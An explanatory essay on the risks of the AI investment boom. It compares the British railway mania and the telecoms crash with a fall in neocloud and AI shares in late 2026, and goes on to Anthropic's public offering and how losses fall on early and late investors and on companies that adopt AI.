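Server orders can fall sharply even if customers want as much computing as before. Suppose a cloud company owns 600,000 servers that last six years. It buys 100,000 a year to replace old ones and another 100,000 to grow. If it decides it has enough capacity, its orders halve, even though it still uses every server it owns.

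A write-down uses no cash, but it reduces reported profit and can put a company in breach of its loan terms. For example, a $100 server with a six-year life has a book value of $67 after two years. An owner that now expects the server to bring in only $40 must record a $27 loss.

A company is more likely to fail after a loss if it borrowed to invest. Suppose a $1 billion data centre loses 40% of its value. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose $400 million and the company survives. If lenders supplied $700 million, the shareholders lose their entire $300 million and the loan exceeds the building's value by $100 million. The company can still survive while the rent it collects covers the interest, but it may fail when the loan is due, because nobody will lend it $700 million against a building worth $600 million.

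*Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI chips. The rent for Nvidia's H100 chip fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. If resale prices fell as much, $1 billion of chips would be worth $430 million after two years, far less than a $700 million loan against them. But Feeley's example ignores repayments. A borrower who repaid the loan evenly over five years would owe $420 million by then, so the danger is mainly in loans that borrowers repay slowly.

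Investors who borrow can also make a fall in share prices larger. A fund that promises twice the daily return on AI shares holds $200 of shares for every $100 of its clients' money. If the shares drop 10%, the fund holds $180 of shares and the clients have $80 left. To get back to two to one, the fund has to sell $20 of shares while prices are falling. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) puts American funds of this type at about $200 billion, which is small compared with the $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded funds. It also reports that hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares had grown by around 40% in a year.

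Falling share prices eventually reduce spending in shops and restaurants. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimates that American households spend about 3 cents a year less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A lasting $10 trillion loss would therefore cut spending by about $300 billion a year. The effect is probably larger relative to incomes than it used to be, because the ratio of share values to income has more than doubled since 2010, according to the BIS's *Progress and peril*.

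### The British railway mania

In the early 1840s Britain's established railways were paying good dividends, and promoters proposed hundreds of new lines. Parliament authorized more than 8,000 miles between 1844 and 1846, over three times the length already open. Companies built only about two-thirds to three-quarters of those miles.

A buyer usually paid a small deposit on each share and promised the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. Suppose a buyer paid £2 down on a £20 share. If investors decided the completed share would be worth only £18, the £2 deposit became worthless and the buyer still owed £18. Buying a share this way was about as risky as borrowing nine-tenths of its price.

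British railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and August 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, according to price indices compiled by the economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner. Construction kept growing long after prices began to fall, because companies could call for money that shareholders had already promised. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or around 7% of national output. The calls drained cash from households and businesses in a year when Britain also had to pay for imported grain. A financial panic followed in October, and the government let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on banknotes.

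The workforce building the railways then shrank from about 250,000 in 1847 to about 100,000 in mid-1849. Railway accounts also came under scrutiny, and George Hudson, the most famous railway promoter, fell from power in 1849 after shareholders discovered that he had paid dividends out of capital. Fewer railways defaulted than the size of the crash might suggest, because the law generally limited a railway's borrowing to a third of its share capital. Most of investors' losses came from low dividends and low share prices.

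Historians disagree about whether railway investors should have known better. Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets*, argued that published traffic figures already showed demand would be too low to justify the construction. Campbell and Turner, in *The Greatest Bubble in History* (2010), found that shares were not obviously overpriced at the peak, given the dividends railways were paying. Both can be right, because between 1845 and 1850 the network grew to about two and a half times its length while revenue only about doubled. Each mile earned less, so the old dividends couldn't last, and an investor who valued shares on current dividends would have missed this.

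The railways themselves flourished. Passengers made about 30 million journeys in 1845, about 70 million in 1850 and about 160 million in 1860.

### The telecoms crash

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s rested on a false claim, repeated by network companies, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, then researchers at the telephone company AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, traffic would grow fourfold at that rate, compared with more than 150-fold at the rate companies claimed. At the same time, engineers learned to send many colours of light down one glass fibre, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. After the crash, by common estimates, companies were using less than 5% of the fibre in the ground in America.

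Telecoms companies had borrowed much of the money they spent. Some equipment makers, including Lucent, had lent customers the money to buy their products, so they lost sales and loans when those customers failed. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. That month Michael Powell, who chaired the American telecoms regulator, told the Senate that the industry had about $1 trillion of debt and had lost roughly $2 trillion of market value and 500,000 jobs.

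The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015. The wider economy suffered much less. The American recession of 2001 was short and mild, though unemployment kept rising until mid-2003.

New owners then bought the networks very cheaply. Global Crossing said its network had cost more than $15 billion. In December 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized company, after creditors had accepted $200 million in place of roughly $11 billion of debt and preferred stock, according to Feeley. That price valued the whole company, including its remaining debt, at about $600 million, or 4% of what the network had cost. In 2004 the Indian company VSNL agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost its American builder, Tyco, roughly $3 billion.

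### What failed booms leave behind

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological change, describes a recurring pattern: investors pour money into new infrastructure, a crash follows, and then people across the economy learn to use it over a longer period. William Janeway, a venture investor and economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that some bubbles are useful because they fund projects too uncertain for careful investors. He thinks a bubble does the least harm when it funds productive assets and stays mostly in the stock market, and the most harm when it fills banks with bad loans.

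Fibre supports the argument, partly because bankruptcy let new owners buy networks for far less than they had cost to build. An owner who spent $15 billion on a network and needs a 10% return has to earn $1.5 billion a year after running costs. A buyer who gets the same network for $600 million needs only $60 million a year, and can charge customers far less. Cheap capacity was therefore available when online video and cloud computing companies needed it.

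Railways only partly support the idea that a failed boom leaves useful infrastructure behind. In *The World's First Railway System*, Mark Casson (2009) designed an alternative British network using what engineers knew at the time, and concluded that about 13,000 miles of line could have provided much the same service as the 20,000 miles that existed by 1914. Competing companies had built duplicate routes, and the mania contributed to that waste. A failed boom should be compared with what slower, better-planned investment would have built, and Britain would surely have built many railways without a mania.

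AI chips fit the argument worst, since they lose most of their value within a few years. Fibre could sit unused until demand grew, and new equipment at each end improved old cable. Feeley thinks the equivalent of fibre is a site with a working power connection. According to Berkeley Lab figures he cites, the median American power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation. A company that bought a connected site from a bankrupt owner could avoid most of a similar wait. But the Bank of England warns that an advanced data centre can quickly become outdated if it can't support the latest chips.

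### The fall of autumn 2026

Lenders were still growing more relaxed in June 2026. That month Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion for a data centre that CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, would use. It paid 7%, compared with 10% on similar bonds the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). But worldwide sales of AI-related debt then fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Michael Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). A few large deals can distort a single month's total, but this drop came before the fall in share prices.

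In early October several companies delayed or withdrew public offerings. They included Firmus Grid, an Australian neocloud, AirTrunk, a data centre operator based in Singapore, and SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese group SoftBank (Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*). SB Energy had been seeking a $50 billion valuation. According to Parekh, it had contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI, but needed $174 billion to fulfil them and had not yet completed a data centre.

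Next, the yield on bonds that CoreWeave had issued in June rose from 9.675% to about 15% by mid-October (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and a six-year bond with interest payments of 9.675% yields 15% a year when it sells for about 80 cents on the dollar. The average yield on bonds with low credit ratings was 8.41% that week, itself an 18-month high (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026), so most of the increase was specific to CoreWeave or its industry.

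Parekh cites a New York Times report that bond investors were pricing in a better than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. CoreWeave's bonds pay 10 percentage points more than safe government bonds, assuming those yield 5%. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the extra 10 points would just compensate them for a 17% chance of default each year, or about 60% over five years. But lenders also want extra pay for bearing risk, so they probably think default is less likely than that.

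A higher market yield makes new borrowing more expensive for CoreWeave, which needs a lot of new money, though it doesn't raise the interest on bonds the company has already sold. CoreWeave had borrowed $35.6 billion by the end of June. It also signs data centre leases of 15 years or more, then rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods. On October 14 its shares fell more than 15.5%. The fall spread the same day to other neoclouds, to Oracle (down 8.8%), and to two of the neoclouds' suppliers, the computer maker Dell (11.3%) and the chipmaker AMD (5.7%), as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*.

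Mike Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff that the market was acting irrationally and that the company's backlog more than supported its debts. In June the backlog was $104 billion and the debt was $35.6 billion. But CoreWeave must pay for power, leases and staff out of that revenue before it can repay lenders. Much of the backlog also depends on OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, and OpenAI could fail to pay its part just when CoreWeave most needs the money.

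Insurers' capital rules make such a squeeze worse. American life insurers are large lenders to data centres. According to Feeley, they have to hold about $1 million of capital against a $100 million bond rated A-, but about $9.5 million against one rated single-B. A weak borrower therefore loses access to some of the most patient lenders. In March CoreWeave borrowed against chips at 2.25 percentage points above a standard overnight interest rate, and in August it paid 5.5 points above. The August loan relied on customers with weaker credit, so the difference doesn't reflect changing sentiment alone.

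The price of CoreWeave's debt fell again on October 22, when a Korean neocloud's public offering also did badly, though analysts said other funding was available to such companies (Burns, 2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*). By November 6, one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 16%, and insuring its debt against default cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*). A few days later, CoreWeave's shares jumped 24.7% in a brief rebound (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*).

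Investors first moved from neoclouds into chipmakers, and then into hyperscalers, because these seemed safer. Eventually they sold those too. The Nasdaq was up as much as 18.7% for the year in October, but down more than 2% by November 20. This fall of about 17% was less than half the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues used to define a crash. Companies on the index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the last week alone, according to Morningstar.

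The Nasdaq then regained roughly two-fifths of its fall by December 1. It rose to 24,130 on November 27, although it was still heading for its worst November since 2008 (Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026)). On December 1 it closed at 24,800 (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026)). That was about 7% above its level at the start of the year.

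The recovery soon faltered. On December 4, the Nasdaq was down 2.4% with an hour of trading left, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter. The selling was concentrated in AI stocks. Nvidia was down 8.1% and CoreWeave 12%, but more shares in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen (Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026)).

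### Did anything fundamental change?

Brad Conger, chief investment officer at the American investment firm Hirtle & Co., told Institutional Investor that nothing fundamental in the case for AI spending had changed. He thought investors had simply recognized that "expectations were just too high". Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's $14 billion public pension fund, said there was no AI bubble yet, citing rising rents even for old chips as a sign of strong demand.

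Conger's remark is little comfort to investors who bought in October. If prices fell 17% without any change in the business, they were wrong either before the fall or after it, and he thinks they were too high before. He also mentioned one change that does seem fundamental, a considerable drop since June in the price of using AI models. This suggested to investors that demand was not unlimited at any price.

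O'Brien's evidence is more direct and also bears on Feeley's argument. If old chips are renting for more, they are better security for loans than the fall in rents up to October 2025 would suggest, although these higher rents are being paid during a shortage.

By early December this episode had clearly gone through the first two stages of a bust, at least for neoclouds. The evidence of cancelled orders was mixed. RegLayer, a data firm, had counted at least 47 large data centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, but local opposition and power shortages explain some of those. In October the four largest builders still planned to spend more in 2026 than they had planned in January. That spending partly reflects earlier promises, as in the railway mania, when construction peaked two years after share prices. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026)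 found that investors' borrowing had amplified some market moves but that little damage had spread from one market to another.

### Official estimates of a larger bust

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has modelled a mild and a severe disappointment. It described the mild one in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026), and the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (2026) reported the severe one in *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局*. The Bank of England published a scenario in July 2026. In The Economist in October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a former senior IMF official, estimated the effect of a repeat of the dot-com crash.

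| Estimate | Assumptions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMF, mild | AI shares fall moderately and credit becomes tighter | World growth 0.4 points lower |
| IMF, severe | AI or its profits fall far short, American investment drops, shares plunge, Asian exports suffer and the dollar weakens | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
| Bank of England | American shares fall 45% over six quarters, companies pay 3.5 points more to borrow relative to safe rates, and the dollar weakens | British output 2.2 points lower |
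| Gopinath | American shares fall as far as they did after 2000 | American households lose over $20 trillion, and American growth is about 2 points lower |

These are scenarios, not forecasts, and the IMF did not say how likely its own are. Its main forecast is for world growth of 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). That forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. If growth would otherwise be about the same in 2028, the severe case would reduce it to around 2%.

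The Bank of England's scenario shows how a failed AI boom could hurt even a country with few AI companies by making credit more expensive. More expensive credit causes about half of the damage to British output, or 1.1 percentage points, and lower share prices cause 36%, or 0.8 points. British banks had already passed stress tests at least as severe. Government bond markets keep working well in the scenario, but the Bank says the consequences could be more serious if they did not.

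American household spending could fall sharply. The American share market was worth about $77 trillion in November, so a 45% fall would erase about $35 trillion. If households cut annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost, spending would fall by roughly $1 trillion a year, or somewhat less because foreigners own part of the market. The IMF warned in January that a correction could spread beyond AI companies, "eroding household wealth" (quoted in PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*).

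### Today's borrowing against 2000 and 2008

Today's share valuations look closer to those of 2000 than today's borrowing does to that of 2008. In October 2025, the Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) found that some measures of American valuations were close to their dot-com peak. Today's debts are harder to compare with those of 2008 because they involve very different obligations.

| | Telecoms, 2002 | American home mortgages, 2008 | AI, late 2026 |
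| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | About $1 trillion of debt | About $11 trillion of debt | Over $4 trillion of hyperscalers' debts and other commitments |
| Compared with a year of American output | About a tenth | About three-quarters | About an eighth |
| Borrowers | Network companies, many of them young | Households | Mainly very profitable companies, plus neoclouds |
| Main lenders | Bond investors, banks and equipment makers | Banks and funds that had themselves borrowed heavily | Bond investors, insurers and private credit funds |

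The $4 trillion figure comes from the Bank of England's November report, as described by Morningstar. The figure includes future rent and purchases, so it overstates what the hyperscalers have borrowed, but it leaves out the neoclouds.

Mortgage losses did so much harm in 2008 because many of the institutions that bore them had little capital and relied on short-term loans, which lenders could refuse to renew. A pension fund that owns a 20-year Alphabet bond can't suffer that kind of run. Most hyperscalers also have high credit ratings and low debt. At the end of 2025, the five largest accounted for only 3% of outstanding investment-grade dollar bonds, according to the Bank of England.

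New borrowing is changing this quickly. The same five companies sold over 15% of such bonds issued in 2026 up to early May. AI companies also accounted for 41% of new borrowing through low-rated American bonds, excluding bonds that replaced old ones. At the end of 2025, they made up just 1% of a leading index of that market. The boom is becoming less like Janeway's harmless kind of bubble, which stays in the share market.

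Banks are involved indirectly, through private credit funds. By mid-2025 they had promised these funds about $445 billion in loans, according to an official US figure cited by Feeley, although the funds lend to many industries besides AI. Nvidia has provided up to $105 billion in guarantees for OpenAI's leases in Ohio. Such guarantees resemble the loans that equipment makers gave telecoms companies, because the supplier would lose money on them at the same time as it lost orders.

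Central banks may also be less able to cut interest rates. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which softened the recession. At the start of December 2026, with inflation high, traders saw a nearly 90% chance that it would raise rates that month, according to Xinhua. A serious bust would slow inflation and could let the Federal Reserve cut rates, but companies that had to refinance before then would pay the higher rate.

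## Early and late: who bears the losses

An investor's losses in a bust depend heavily on the price she paid, while the losses of a company that uses the technology depend on what it spent, what it learned and whether its suppliers survive. One group can do well even if the other does badly, as when companies rented cheap capacity on telecoms networks that had ruined their first owners.

### One price chart, very different results

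Suppose a share rises from $100 to $300 and then falls to $120. An early investor who put in $100 now has $120, while late investors who put in $1,000 at the top have $400. The share is still up 20% from its starting price, but as a group these investors have lost 53%, with $520 left of the $1,100 they put in.

The result for investors as a whole depends on who received the $1,000. If the company sold new shares, the money went to the company, which put more money at risk, and its shareholders are $580 poorer. If the late investors bought from earlier shareholders, the money went to those sellers, who had paid about $333 for the shares and made a profit of $667. All the investors together, including the sellers, then gained 20%, as the chart shows.

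The money-weighted return is the single yearly rate that would turn all the payments into the final sum, so it takes into account how much money was invested at each date. If the rise and the fall each took a year and the late investors bought new shares, the rate r solves 100(1 + r)² + 1,000(1 + r) = 520, which gives about −50% a year. Someone who bought at $100 and held would have earned 9.5% a year.

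Dichev (2007) calculated this return for whole stock markets in *What Are Stock Investors' Actual Historical Returns?* He counted only money that moved between shareholders and companies, through share issues, dividends and buybacks, because trades between shareholders cancel out. The table also includes a later calculation from Keswani and Stolin (2008), *Dollar-weighted returns to stock investors*.

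| Market and period | Buy and hold, per year | Money-weighted, per year | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York and American exchanges, 1926–2002 (Dichev) | 9.9% | 8.6% | 1.3 points |
| Nasdaq, 1973–2002 (Dichev) | 9.6% | 4.3% | 5.3 points |
| Nasdaq, 1973–2006 (Keswani and Stolin) | 10.4% | 7.5% | 2.9 points |

The Nasdaq gap is so large because investors put $1.1 trillion into Nasdaq share offerings between 1998 and 2000, as Zweig explains in *How to Lose $9 Trillion in a Bull Market*. But adding four more years of data cuts the gap almost in half. Keswani and Stolin also found that the gap on the older exchanges was slightly negative over the last two-thirds of Dichev's period.

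Hayley (2014), in *Hindsight Effects in Dollar-Weighted Returns*, raised the deeper objection that a money-weighted return can fall even when investors' timing hasn't made them poorer. Adding money just before poor returns lowers it and does make them poorer. But adding money just after good returns also lowers it, even if later returns are ordinary, because the good years then count for less in the average.

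A variation on one of Hayley's examples separates the two effects. Suppose an investment gains or loses 10% each year on the toss of a fair coin. An investor puts in $100, then adds $1,000 after the first year if that year was good. Her average profit is zero whether or not she adds the $1,000. But her money-weighted return averages −2.2% a year across the four possible outcomes, compared with −0.25% if she never adds anything.

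In Dichev's Nasdaq data, new investment was about twice as strongly linked to good returns beforehand as to poor returns afterwards. Hayley finds that hindsight explains most of the gap on the older exchanges, and that bad timing cost Nasdaq investors much less than Dichev's 5.3-point gap suggests. That 5.3-point figure is therefore a poor guide to what bad timing will cost investors in the next boom. Even so, people who bought new internet shares in early 2000 lost most of their money.

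Zweig has since had doubts too. In a long rising market, anyone who saves a little each month will earn less than someone who invested everything at the start, and almost nobody has all their savings at the start. Fried, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Stock Investors' Returns are Exaggerated*, likewise conclude that most of the difference between reported returns and what shareholders as a group earned comes from the treatment of reinvested dividends. They find that timing has mattered more in recent decades, as companies have sold and bought back more shares.

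### Funds launched when a theme is already popular

Fund companies can make late buying easier by launching a fund once a theme has caught on. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange. In *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2022) studied nearly every stock ETF traded in the United States up to 2019. They separated broad funds from specialized ones, which follow a single industry or a theme such as cannabis or working from home.

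In their first five years, specialized funds earned about 6 percentage points a year less than a portfolio with similar exposure to the market and a few other standard risks. That shortfall adds up to around 30% over the five years. If the comparison portfolio earned 8% a year, $10,000 invested in it would grow to about $14,700 in five years, while the same amount in a specialized fund would grow to about $11,000. Broad funds had almost no shortfall.

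Fees explain little of this, since specialized funds charged only about 0.15 percentage points a year more than broad ones. Launch timing explains more, because the indexes these funds tracked had done unusually well in the three years before launch, then lost those gains. A provider can bring an ETF to market in as little as 75 days, which is fast enough to launch while a theme is still popular but usually too slow for the fund's investors to benefit from the price rise. After the first five years, the remaining shortfall was too small to distinguish from chance.

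Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that investors knowingly accepted poor returns from specialized funds in exchange for insurance, as a translator might buy AI shares to offset work lost to AI. Money flowed into most specialized funds at launch, but the flows faded faster than at broad funds and responded more to recent results. Investors who had bought the funds as insurance would have less reason to leave after a bad year.

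The size of the estimated loss depends partly on the method. It is smaller when the calculation also adjusts for the low returns that fast-growing, unprofitable companies tend to earn. An earlier study found roughly flat returns after launch, partly because it left out funds that had closed within three years. None of these data cover the AI boom, although the Chinese chip fund that took in most of its money just before losing 37% fits the pattern.

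### Who bought and who sold after March 2000

Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, used Nasdaq's records of each trade to find out who was buying as hedge funds and other institutions sold. The records name the broker on each side, so the researchers could tell fairly well whether the customer was an individual or an institution such as a mutual fund or hedge fund.

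Between March 8 and the end of April 2000, institutions sold about 0.9% of the technology sector's total value. Most groups of individual investors bought, above all customers of discount brokers, which charge little and give no advice. The sector's shares fell 32% between March 27 and April 28.

The researchers also used quarterly lists of holdings to work out who had put new money into technology shares over longer periods:

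| Share of net purchases | January 1997 to March 2000 | April 2000 to March 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions | 64% | 36% |
| Individuals, directly | 17% | 49% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19% | 15% |
| Total | $159 billion | $75 billion |

Individuals put in about $47 billion in the year after the peak, when the sector lost 73% of its value. They had invested $58 billion in the previous three and a quarter years.

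But institutions as a group also lost money. They had done most of the buying as prices rose, and they bought roughly another $27 billion as prices fell. Among the largest companies, the shares that institutions had bought most heavily relative to individuals fell further than the rest. Many of these institutions were investing for individuals, so a saver could lose money through a fund without choosing a technology share.

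Both institutions and individuals bought more shares than they sold over that year. The extra shares came from companies and insiders. Griffin and colleagues attribute 15% of the new supply to insiders' sales, 14% to companies going public and 30% to other new shares, such as those that executives received as pay.

After a public offering, insiders usually have to wait for a lock-up period to end before they can sell their shares. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson linked the internet crash to an unprecedented wave of expiring lock-ups. Griffin and colleagues disagree, noting that the wave had begun by August 1999 and that about 70% of the lock-ups in their sample ended more than three months before or after the share price peaked.

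### What Anthropic's offering passed on

An early shareholder can pass on risk by selling shares to another private investor, in the public offering, or on the exchange afterwards. Private sales can happen years before an offering, for example when a company lets its staff sell shares to new investors. These buyers take over the risk, often with less information than a public company would have to publish.

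Early shareholders can also benefit without selling anything. Suppose a company has 90 shares with a fundamental value of $50 each, or $4,500 in total, and sells 10 new shares for $100 each. The company is now worth $5,500, or $55 a share. The early shareholders have gained $5 a share and the new ones have lost $45. If the original shares were worth $150 each instead, the same sale would cost early shareholders $5 a share and earn the new ones $45.

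Almost all the shares in Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 were new. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.1 billion shares at $83 each and receiving $91.6 billion. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million, about 2% of the total. The sellers were the seven founders, who received around $280 million each, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought another $26 billion of new shares at the same price in a private sale.

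Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they fell below the $83 offering price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They touched $73.85 on November 25 and closed at $121.04 on December 3 (快科技, 2026, *Anthropic上演大反转*).

| Price paid | Result at the November 25 low | Result at the December 3 close |
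| --- | --- | --- |
| $83, in the offering | −11% | +46% |
| About $97, at the first day's close | −24% | +25% |
| $111.50, in the first trade | −34% | +9% |

In late November, the founders seemed to have sold at a good time. But by December 3, the shares each founder had sold were worth about $129 million more than the founder had received for them. The next morning, the share price reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

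Nobody can say yet whether the people who bought in November were early or late. In *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Terrats (2026), who runs a company that builds on Anthropic's models, thinks two weeks is far too short to judge. But he also notes that shares in 11 of the 15 largest American public offerings since 2006 were below their offering price a year later.

The early venture funds are much safer. Terrats lists four, including Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures, whose stakes are worth more than ten times what they paid. If the price fell by 80%, a fund with a tenfold gain would still have twice its money. But most of these gains exist only on paper until the funds can sell.

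Staff could sell sooner, starting with 10% of their shares on the first day, as Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the maximum for that first release at 315 million shares, including those of directors and officers other than the founders. Lock-ups on up to 303 million more shares end on December 15, and three further releases follow by February 2. By then, around 2.75 billion shares could be available to trade, compared with 1.13 billion in the offering. These releases needn't push the price down, because buyers know the dates in advance and many holders may keep their shares.

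Index funds will be among the buyers. The index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of November, and Dina cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. The schoolteacher's pension fund may have acquired Anthropic shares this way.

### Who gets paid first

When a company fails, the type of claim an investor holds can matter more than the date of purchase. Lenders with a claim on particular assets normally come first, then other lenders, then holders of preferred shares and finally ordinary shareholders. Suppose a neocloud fails in its fifth year and its assets, all pledged to one lender, sell for $500 million:

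| Investor | Invested | Amount | Gets back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender with a claim on the assets | Year 4 | $400 million | $400 million |
| Bondholders with no such claim | Year 3 | $300 million | $100 million |
| Late shareholders | Year 3 | $200 million | Nothing |
| Early shareholders | Year 1 | $50 million | Nothing |

The lender, which invested last, recovers everything, while the first investors recover nothing unless they sold along the way. But the lender's recovery depends on what the assets sell for. If they sold for only $200 million, the lender would lose half its money and the bondholders would lose all of theirs.

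Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which typically let them take their money back before founders and staff get anything. Suppose investors put $100 million into an AI developer near the top of the boom, and the developer is later sold for $120 million. These late investors can take $100 million, leaving $20 million for earlier investors, founders and staff. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones when a company goes public, so people who buy shares on the exchange don't get this protection.

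### Companies that adopt early or late

A company that uses AI is early if it changes how it works before most others do. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery explain how a company that moves first can learn sooner than its rivals, secure scarce resources such as good locations, and win customers who later find it costly to switch. But latecomers can copy what worked, wait until they know which technology customers want, and overtake a first mover that is reluctant to abandon its old equipment.

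Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of the pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10%. Earlier studies had made pioneers look much more successful, partly because they left out failed companies. Companies that led their markets during the early growth years did much better, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

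That is weak evidence for waiting 13 years. Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders for their success, and many other late entrants presumably failed. The pioneers they studied were also selling a new kind of product. An insurer that buys AI to process claims takes a smaller risk, because it can go back to its old methods and stay in business.

Suppose one insurer spends $12 million on AI in year 1, mostly on redesigning its work, and saves $4 million a year starting in year 2. A second insurer waits until year 4, when better tools and published examples have cut the cost to $5 million, and saves $4 million a year starting in year 5.

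| Position after eight years | Early insurer | Late insurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything goes to plan | +$16 million | +$11 million |
| The early insurer's supplier fails, costing it $4 million to switch and a year's savings | +$8 million | +$11 million |
| The supplier fails, and the late insurer also loses customers worth $1 million a year from year 5 | +$8 million | +$7 million |

If nothing goes wrong, the late insurer misses three years of savings but spends $7 million less. The early insurer therefore comes out ahead if AI saves more than about $2.3 million a year. If the technology never works, the early insurer loses $12 million, while the late one can avoid spending anything if it follows the early insurer's results.

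Falling prices help late adopters less than they seem to. An insurer that already pays for AI by use gets a price cut on the same day as a newcomer. It can't recover what it spent on retraining staff and connecting the system to its records, but some of that work remains useful with another supplier. A company that bought its own chips is worse off, because a rival can rent newer ones for less.

Dependence on one supplier is harder to judge from the outside. At the time of its offering, Anthropic had over 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Terrats. Nearly a quarter of its revenue came from two customers, and many of the largest had no long-term contract. Customers without long contracts can leave easily if something goes wrong, but if the two largest customers left, the others might then depend on a much weaker company.

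### When each group is more exposed

A low purchase price protects an early investor only up to a point. With a peak of $300, the fall that would wipe out her gain depends on what she paid:

| Price paid | Fall from the peak that removes the whole gain |
| --- | --- |
| $50 | 83% |
| $100 | 67% |
| $200 | 33% |
| $280 | 7% |

A fall as large as the Nasdaq's 78% after March 2000 would take the share from $300 to $66, so even an investor who bought at $100 would lose about a third of her original investment if she never sold. If the company went bankrupt, she would probably lose all of it, despite having bought at a low price.

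An early investor can also become a late one. If she buys one share at $100 and then, encouraged by her success, invests $1,000 more at $300, she loses 53%, the same as the whole group in the first example. She is most exposed if she keeps buying as prices rise, holds a single company, or can't sell because of a lock-up.

Late investors are most exposed if they borrowed or will need the money soon. Those who can keep investing after a fall may recover their losses before the price returns to its peak. Someone who invests $1,000 at $300 a share and another $1,000 at $120 has paid an average of about $171. The price then has to rise 43% from $120 for her to break even, compared with 150% if she had bought only at the top. Buying more after a fall works much better with a broad index than with one company, which may never recover.

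An early adopter is most exposed when it has rebuilt its work around one supplier's product and can't easily go back, especially if it borrowed to pay for the change. It is in less danger if it can switch suppliers and has kept people who know how to do the work without AI. Even if its supplier fails, its staff's experience may help it use the cheaper services that other companies offer after the bust.

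A company that waits until after a bust to adopt AI may find low prices, proven products and experienced people looking for work. But banks may have become cautious about lending for technology, and the surviving suppliers, with fewer competitors, may be able to charge more. Waiting is riskiest in markets where customers rarely switch. An insurer that loses clients during the boom, for example, may not win them back by cutting its costs five years later. A company that runs no trials of its own while it waits also learns very little, and could repeat the mistakes its rivals made years earlier.

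## How much to stake: compound growth against all-or-nothing bets

An investor often can't tell whether she is early or late, but she can decide how much of her wealth to risk. A bet that makes money on average can still ruin her if she stakes too much on it, because each loss leaves her with less to bet next time.

### Why the average misleads

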